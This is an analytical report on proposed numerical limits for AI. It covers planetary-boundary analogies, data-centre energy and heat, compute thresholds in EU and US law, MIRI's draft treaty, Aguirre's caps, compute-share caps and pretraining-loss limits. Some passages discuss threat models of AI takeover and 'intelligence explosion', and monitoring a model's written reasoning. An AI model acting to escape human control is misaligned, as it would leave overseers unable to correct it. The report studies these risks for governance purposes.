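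They also write that caps guarantee sustainability "by definition". A cap guarantees that use stays below it, but that use is sustainable only if the cap is low enough, and neither paper suggests a level.

Creutzig, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health*, propose regulating data, energy and compute. They reason that these inputs affect social, environmental and safety risks, so controlling them would help with all three. They also want limits on AI that acts autonomously. More broadly, they argue that the world should govern AI as a *global commons*, a term usually applied to things that belong to no country, such as the high seas and the atmosphere.

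The description does not fit AI itself very well. Anyone can release carbon dioxide into the air, and it is hard to stop them, but chips and leading models have owners who decide who may use them and at what price. People do share the climate, the power grid and the risk of an accident. That may be enough to justify common rules, but a government that accepted this argument would still be regulating private property inside its own borders.

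These papers are less independent of one another than they look. Daniel O'Neill is an author of all three, and Felix Creutzig is an author of two. Creutzig also helped write the "Earth alignment" proposal, which deals with AI's effect on the environment.

*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) lists barriers that might slow AI down, including organised public resistance and shortages of training data and electricity. AI would run into these barriers whether or not anyone wanted it to stop, so they are not boundaries in Rockström's sense. The data shortage has eased because reasoning models now generate much of their own training material, but the IEA still reports a scramble for chips, grid connections and power equipment.

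### What the real boundaries imply for data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's update projected 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook* has raised this slightly, to about 1,000 TWh. If the electricity and emissions projections both start from 2025, electricity use roughly doubles while emissions rise by 70%, so emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 17%. These totals include data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

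The update also expected data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which would still be only about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. The doubling implies that data centres now emit around 175 million tonnes, or 0.3% of the 57.1 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that humanity released in 2023. Thomä and Caldecott likewise expect digital services to add less than 0.1°C to global warming.

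The climate boundary does not determine whether 350 million tonnes is too much. Read literally, it leaves no budget for anyone, since the world is already past the carbon dioxide limit. Governments would have to decide how fast the world should cut emissions and then how much of the remaining emissions to allot to data centres, and the answer depends heavily on the rule they use.

One possible rule is that every industry keeps its present share of global emissions. If the world halved its emissions over a decade, data centres could then emit about 90 million tonnes a year, a quarter of what the IEA projects for 2035. Another rule would reward industries that help others cut their emissions, which could allow AI to keep growing. The IEA has estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could save 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, four times what data centres themselves are projected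 to emit. But those savings depend on policies and investment far outside the AI industry, and data centres that run on fossil fuel produce emissions whether or not the savings happen.

Even the present share is uncertain. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) collects estimates of data-centre emissions around 2020 that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes. Much of the difference depends on whether researchers count emissions from making the equipment as well as from running it.

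A carbon limit would not necessarily restrict the amount of AI. Coal-fired power emits roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so generating 1,000 TWh from coal would emit about a billion tonnes. Wind or nuclear power would emit around a hundredth as much. An industry with enough clean electricity could grow many times over and still keep to its share.

The freshwater boundary is even less useful. Google's data centres consumed 28 billion litres (0.028 cubic kilometres) of water in 2023, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues. That is seven millionths of the 4,000 cubic kilometres a year that the first version of the boundary allowed worldwide. But the effects of water use are local. A data centre that Google planned in Uruguay during a drought would have used as much water as 55,000 people, which is a good reason for a local rule even though it would add almost nothing to the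 global total.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) wrote *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society. They argue that AI's indirect effects may matter more than the direct effects of data centres. For example, AI can help companies find and extract more oil. They want developers to assess such effects before releasing a model or building on a large scale, and they want governments to align AI with planetary boundaries. They acknowledge that companies' secrecy makes it impossible to put precise figures on the harm.

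*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim. It proposes that people should steer the development and use of AI towards a stable planet. This principle is so general that it rules out very little. Falk and Gaffney (2026) try to turn it into demands on the companies that run the largest computing networks, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers*.

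Falk and Gaffney's most specific demand is that for each hour a new data centre draws power, the company should ideally add as much clean electricity in the same region. This would be stricter than current practice, which lets a company buy certificates from a distant wind farm and count its power as clean. They also ask companies to favour uses of AI that cut emissions on a large scale, and to publish what they consume.

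Falk and Gaffney accept that a rise in emissions may be unavoidable, provided it is temporary and an absolute decline follows. They set no maximum for the rise and no date for the decline, and leave each company to announce its own, so a company could meet the standard with a high peak and a distant date. They do insist that companies cannot simply subtract the emissions that AI saves elsewhere from the emissions it causes. They disclose that several companies shaping the AI economy are members of their organisation, the Exponential Roadmap Initiative, or belong to its wider circle.

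### Is waste heat a tenth boundary?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, argue that AI and the heat it gives off should count as a tenth planetary boundary. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so more computing produces more heat, even when the power is clean.

They calculate how much more heat the Earth can take. Warming has about 0.3°C to go before it reaches 1.5°C, and they put the energy needed to warm the climate system by one degree at 4.76 × 10²³ joules:

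0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³ ≈ 1.42 × 10²³ joules.

The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it sends back to space, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over its whole surface. The proposal's "countdown" of 6.5 years is based on this rate, and its proponents say unchecked growth in computing could shorten it to four or five.

They give no figure for AI's own heat, which they call "currently a minor factor". It is easy to estimate. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and a year has 8,760 hours, so their average power was

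485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 GW.

The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the heat is

5.5 × 10¹⁰ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.0001 watts per square metre.

The climate boundary is 1 watt per square metre, roughly nine thousand times the heat from data centres when spread over the Earth's surface. Data centres account for about four and a half hours of the 6.5-year countdown. At their 2025 level, they alone would take some 80,000 years to supply the 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Counting the heat that power stations lose while generating the electricity might triple data centres' contribution, but it would still be very small.

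The carbon dioxide from data centres matters more than their heat. They emit 175 million tonnes a year, and about half of it stays in the air, which raises the concentration by roughly 0.01 ppm. By the standard approximation, that traps about 0.00014 watts per square metre, slightly more than the waste heat. The heat escapes to space, but much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries, and the next year's emissions add to it. After ten years at the present rate, the accumulated gas would trap more than ten times as much energy as the computers give off.

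Zhu and Zhu wrongly describe the whole imbalance of 1.36 watts per square metre as human waste heat. Nearly all of it is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. All human energy use comes to only about 0.04 watts per square metre.

The best argument for their position is exponential growth. If data centres' electricity use grew by 50% every year, as it did for AI data centres in 2025, their heat would reach 1 watt per square metre in about 23 years. But by then they would be using about 25 times as much energy as all of humanity does now. A shortage of power stations would stop this growth long before the heat did, and Zhu and Zhu themselves list the electricity grid as a constraint.

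They also want the boundary to reflect AI's benefits, such as the energy it could save elsewhere and any greenhouse gases it helps to cut. Counting these benefits makes the proposal more reasonable, but it also makes a tenth boundary unnecessary, because the boundary would then measure AI's net effect on the climate, which already has one. Rockström and his co-authors rejected other candidates in 2024 for the same reason.

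### Which proposals contain a number

| Proposal | What it would limit | How far it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Boundaries | 45 threats to social stability | Thresholds in preparation |
| Wiesner and colleagues; O'Neill and colleagues | Energy or compute used by data centres | Type of cap, but no level |
| Creutzig and colleagues | Data, energy and compute | Names what to regulate |
| Falk and Gaffney | Emissions of the largest computing companies | Rise, then fall; companies choose the dates |
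| Zhu and Zhu | Heat absorbed by the whole Earth | 1.42 × 10²³ joules, with no share for AI |

Only Zhu and Zhu offer a numerical limit, which is a limit on global warming expressed in different units. The work on compute budgets has a measurable quantity but no estimate of the level at which danger begins. Silicon Boundaries lists many dangers, most of which have no settled measure. For now it uses "boundary" mainly to organise concerns, as do Schön and colleagues and the Earth alignment principle. A government could use such a list to decide what to monitor, but not yet to determine whether a company had gone too far.

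## Which numerical limits on AI exist or have been proposed?

Unlike the sustainability proposals, AI law already contains specific numbers, which are thresholds that trigger legal requirements. AI safety researchers have proposed other numbers, most of them caps. The proposed caps on a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

### Thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
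|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents (usually within 15 days) | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
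| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and reports on models, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU only presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses systemic risk. A company can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that the EU's total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, whereas most published estimates cover only the main training run. A model can therefore exceed the threshold even if its published estimate is lower.

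The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, and order a company to correct it or take it off the market, according to an article in the Chinese business press (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The fines differ far more than the thresholds. Europe's maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million in Europe. In New York, the same company could be fined at most $1 million for a first violation, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports, and $3 million for a repeat violation.

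New York opened the registration portal for its AI safety law on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public will not see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends the states' emphasis on transparency on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

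None of these laws limits the size of a training run. A company could exceed the compute thresholds by any amount and still comply, as long as it did the required testing and paperwork. The EU can order a model off the market, but only because of a breach or a serious risk.

The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that two New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, comes closer to a cap. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would let a state office limit the compute that a developer uses for training and for automated AI research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specify a number, so officials would choose it. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years.

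### Where the round numbers came from

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold dates from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above that size. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American threshold was above every model then in use and would cover the next generation. European negotiators agreed that December on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which covered GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models.

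President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had already put the same number into a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also use the number, and it is now the American standard.

Powers of ten are convenient because training compute used to grow fast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found it grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, training compute would take about a year and a half to grow from the European threshold to the American one.

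Legislators chose the thresholds by looking at which companies and models they would cover, without an estimate of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California agreed with a reader who suggested that political feasibility had set the thresholds. A trigger set at the wrong level creates some paperwork for a harmless model or lets a dangerous one avoid scrutiny for a while. The same mistake would matter more in a cap, which could rule out a useful technology or allow a disaster.

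### Aguirre's two caps

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants to prevent *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two caps. The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The rate cap would stop a model of legal size from running on an enormous number of chips, which a training cap alone would not prevent.

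Aguirre's reasons for capping compute are mostly practical. Anyone can copy software, but AI chips are expensive, and a few companies control their production. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of the chips. Aguirre accepts that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He expects governments may have to lower the caps as training methods improve. When he wrote, no company had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, so nobody would have had to give up an existing one.

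According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, when a small model is trained on a larger one's answers, the larger model's training compute counts toward the small model's total. Otherwise a company could train a giant model in secret, use it to teach a small one, and declare only the small one's compute. Compute used for discarded trial models does not count.

Aguirre would use the chips to enforce the caps. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor". Without it, the chips would stop working, like a phone reported stolen. The United States would begin by asking companies to halt runs above the cap, and might lift the halt if other countries refused to follow. An international agency would later oversee the caps and could raise or lower them. Countries that stayed out would be sanctioned by losing access to advanced chips, but for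 members the limit would depend mainly on making a breach physically difficult.

### The MIRI draft treaty

MIRI's researchers think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

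The draft also closes the loophole that low-precision numbers create in FLOP counts. A developer must report the actual number of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. People could keep using these models, since many are freely available and nobody could recall them. MIRI set the limit below the current frontier partly to allow for better algorithms, which achieve more with the same computation. The treaty would also restrict research into such algorithms.

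MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Companies can predict pretraining loss from compute fairly well, but nobody knows which level of loss corresponds to a dangerous ability. MIRI admits that its own number is a gamble, and compares setting it to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Rockström's group was just as cautious about carbon dioxide, but it had a range to work from, which MIRI does not.

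Countries have capped weapons tests before to limit the weapons they could develop. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which made larger warheads harder to develop. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what its members already had, and they scrapped dozens of large warships.

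The treaty's enforcement clauses would let a state that has doubts about another demand an explanation within five days and then ask for an inspection. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, could impose closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These clauses would also apply to countries outside the treaty, and members would promise not to retaliate for a justified strike.

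Council decisions require consensus, so the council could not condemn China or the United States without that country's agreement. The veto in the UN Security Council creates the same obstacle. Under the draft, either country could still act alone, but attacking the other's data centres would risk nuclear war. A threat to attack would be more believable against a small country than between the two countries that matter most.

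### From FLOP to chips

A cap in FLOP is easier to picture as a number of chips. The draft treaty rates the H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that speed. Suppose also that the training run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) without interruption. One chip then performs

9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

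Dividing each limit by this figure gives the number of chips that would reach it in 100 days.

| Limit | Used by | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI, for monitoring | 3 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI, as a cap | 290 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, as a trigger | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York, as a trigger | 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre, as a cap | 290,000 |

Half as many chips can perform the same amount of computation in twice the time. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would take five years.

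The rate cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed, or 250,000 at 40%. A regulator would have to decide whether to count what the chips can do or what they are doing. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the cap would allow

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second.

If each AI agent produces 50 tokens a second, the cap would allow ten million agents to work at once. A large company could do a great deal of automated research with that many.

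The definition of a "system" could make the cap looser still. A popular chatbot runs as thousands of separate copies, each serving different people. Aguirre's appendix estimates the rate from the speed of the whole cluster, so all the copies in it would share one cap. If a regulator instead counted each copy as a system, the cap would hardly affect anyone.

### Permits and shares

Aguirre and MIRI propose limits on each model or system, so neither proposal caps the world's total compute. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a cap on the combined compute of all high-stakes training runs in a given period. A regulator would issue permits up to that total, and developers could trade them, as companies have traded emission permits in the EU since 2005. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying.

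Independent evaluators would also give each developer a risk multiplier. A company that wanted to use 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for half that amount if it had strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, or twice that amount if it had weak safeguards and a multiplier of 2. This would reward safety work. It also means the total amount of computing is not fixed, because developers could together use twice the cap if they all earned a multiplier of 0.5.

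Christoph's plan is closer to a planetary boundary than the others because it starts from a total and leads to a method for dividing it. But he gives no figure for the total. Europe's carbon market began with too many permits, and their price collapsed and stayed low until regulators tightened the cap. He acknowledges that compute is not harmful in itself and that developers might split their work into pieces too small to need permits.

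A cap can also limit the share of its compute that a company uses for one purpose. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute for capabilities research, which includes training stronger models, experiments on better algorithms, and the AI agents that help with both. In their illustrative company, that share is 64%. Companies could use the rest of their compute to serve customers or do safety research. They would publish how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures.

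They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities outpace human control. They say a year is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in the details.

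A cap on the share of a company's compute used for research allows more research compute as the company grows. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3, but if the company doubles its total compute every year, research compute returns to its original level in just over two years. The cap would have to keep falling to hold research compute constant. However, a share is much harder to make obsolete than a fixed number of FLOP, and setting it doesn't require knowing which models are dangerous.

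Earlier in 2026, Larsen, Dean and other members of their group, the AI Futures Project, had suggested minimum shares. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the examples of 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share, so auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety. They also suggest letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback of AI into its own development without limiting compute.

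### Limits on buildings

Some communities are limiting AI by restricting data centres. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict them, by CNBC's count, and voted against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

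Unlike any proposed compute cap, these votes are binding, and they address harms to the voters themselves. But they are weak limits on AI, because a company that cannot build in one county can look for a site in another, and people in the first county can still use its models. Keep the Future Human makes the same point about any local ban on a technology. Enough local refusals could slow the growth of computing by making sites scarce and expensive, but nobody would have decided what the total should be.

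A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* lists data-centre moratoriums, token taxes and six-month training pauses as measures with significant downsides. It recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies use for research and development. Data centres also serve customers, so a moratorium would hold back ordinary use of AI as well as the research that worries people.

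### Numbers that start from risk

In other dangerous industries, regulators usually start with the harm they will accept and derive a technical limit from it. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk. Companies must then show that their products stay within it, and inspectors check. AI companies have mostly made these decisions themselves.

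The American nuclear regulator set its goal in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. About five in every 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit is

0.001 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year.

Engineers find it easier to work with a related target that each reactor should have less than a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage in any year. With about 95 American reactors, that allows roughly one such accident a century.

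The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours has a similar history. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred possible faults that could bring it down, and divided the risk equally among them:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

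Both calculations contain a value judgement and some round numbers, as planetary boundaries do. But they also use accident statistics, and engineers can test a pump or a wing thousands of times to measure how often it fails. There is no such record for AI systems escaping control. New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This is only half of a risk threshold, because the Act sets no limit on the probability of such an incident.

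Lifland and colleagues do offer a probability. They regard a maximum level of risk as the ideal form of regulation, and give as an example a rule that companies must cause less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year this adds up to

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

The figure was only an illustration, but no nuclear or aviation regulator would accept anything close to it. Lifland and colleagues also concede that risk estimates for AI are subjective, which makes this rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse than a limit on compute.

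### Objections to caps

A cap delays any benefits the next models would have brought. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits at stake. IFP would limit AI only if automated research crossed a risk threshold that experts had set in advance. Companies would then move resources from that research to uses such as new applications. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it requires someone to notice in time that the threshold has been crossed.

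Larsen and Dean's cap loses relatively little in the short run, because the compute it takes from research can serve customers instead. MIRI's treaty loses far more, and in a shorter 2026 version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty would keep existing models available and allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars, but the halt might last for decades. They think it is worth these losses even if the chance of human extinction is "only" 10%. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 would reasonably reject the treaty, and no evidence so far can settle which estimate is right.

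Caps could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The MIRI treaty would let them keep models that no newcomer could legally match. A 15% share would let the company with the most chips do the most research. Auctioned permits would go to whoever could pay, though Christoph would use some of the proceeds to help countries that lack the means to evaluate AI. Aguirre's cap is less open to this objection because it is set above every existing model, so it would stop the leaders first and let others catch up. It would therefore most restrict the companies with the greatest power to block it.

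Governments give the most weight to the objection that a rival will not stop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is still about right, Larsen and Dean's one-year delay would erase the American lead unless China also slowed down.

Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down somewhat even without an agreement. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American ones, and could also steal American models and methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. The gap would close more slowly, but it would still close, because Chinese companies also do their own research. Scher and colleagues instead conclude from the six months that only a halt covering every country would work. Their treaty would openly give up the American lead in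 exchange for inspectors in Chinese data centres.

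## Does any measure of AI's scale track danger well enough to carry a fixed limit?

A fixed limit on carbon dioxide makes sense because a tonne of the gas traps as much heat whether it comes from a new power station or an old one. Engineers can build power stations that emit less, but they cannot change how much heat each tonne traps in the air, so 350 ppm has the same effect today as it did in 2009.

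For a limit on AI's scale to work, the measured quantity, such as training compute, must be a good guide to what models can do. Their capabilities, or how widely people use them, must in turn be a good guide to harm. Compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, at a rate researchers can roughly estimate. They have much less data on how capability or use relates to harm.

### Why a compute limit goes out of date

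Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, for example by improving the design of the network or the choice of training data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. What takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take, two years from now,

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is less than a third of the EU's trigger threshold. The sixfold rate may not continue, but a slower one would only postpone the problem. If efficiency only tripled each year, the figure would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Aguirre's cap on training is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, a gap that progress at the sixfold rate would cover in less than four years.

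Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the thresholds in California and New York. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

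"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶. He also guessed that methods new in 2026 had cut the compute needed for a given model by a factor of about three. The opening post called the news bad for any treaty that relies on monitoring large clusters, since a smaller, hidden cluster could do more than negotiators had assumed.

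Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need vast amounts of it for experiments and generating training data. If he is right, a company's total research compute is a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest run. That favours a limit like Larsen and Dean's, on the share of compute that goes to research, over a cap on each model.

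### What a count of training compute leaves out

Officials could account for better algorithms by lowering the number every year, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, argues in an article with writers from Google DeepMind that regular updates would probably not be enough. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90–99% of all training compute. Companies now get much of a model's ability in other ways.

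In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's o1 was probably its earlier model GPT-4o with reinforcement learning on top. Epoch AI estimates that this added less than 10% to the compute. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, while the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed almost nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a maths competition from 10% to 71%, with a fifth of the compute that pretraining had taken.

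Some of o1's improvement came from computing for longer before it answered. Anyone who runs a model can therefore make it more capable after training, and a cap on training does not limit this gain. Tools have a similar effect, since a model that can run code and search the web does better on many tests than the same model without them.

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. To close this loophole, Aguirre's plan also counts the large model's compute, but an inspector who has only the small model cannot easily tell which larger model it was trained to imitate.

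The size of the largest training runs has not risen steadily. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which draws on Epoch's figures.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to reduce risk. Small models often outperform older models many times their size. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, alongside an index that combines several measures of risk. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in America, Europe, Britain and China were relying on pretraining scale just as companies turned to other methods. He also reported growing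 evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling. OpenAI's results from 2026 contradict that evidence, but they do not make compute thresholds a reliable measure of risk.

Like Koessler and colleagues, Epoch AI still sees compute as useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, and adds that auditors can check the figures and compare them across companies. But compute is a weak basis for a cap, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more ability than a FLOP of pretraining, and nobody knows how the two compare.

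### A limit on pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes measuring what pretraining achieves instead of the compute that goes into it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's *pretraining loss*, which AI companies normally keep secret.

To measure the loss, a company gives a newly pretrained model some text that it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

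loss = average of −ln(*p*) over the whole text.

A model that always gave the right token a 40% chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. OpenAI tests its models on text from its own software code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 on this text, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. An unreleased model reached 0.732.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He leaves the level of the first limit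 to an industry standard.

A limit on a model's loss resembles a planetary boundary more closely than any compute cap does. It has a measurable quantity, a range in which a scientist expects a serious change, and a line that people would draw before that range. Better pretraining algorithms would not make the limit obsolete, because a model that predicts text better has a lower loss however its developer achieved it.

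OpenAI could reach the range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the non-profit evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, going from 0.732 to 0.70 takes

(0.732 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.2 years,

or about two and a half months. Getting to 0.68 takes four.

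The evidence for the range is thin. It is extrapolated from one company's models, and Pachocki's equivalent of the 350 ppm boundary for carbon dioxide has nothing like the geological record behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

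### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomes the data but has three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. He compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reports them. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

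| Model | Company | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
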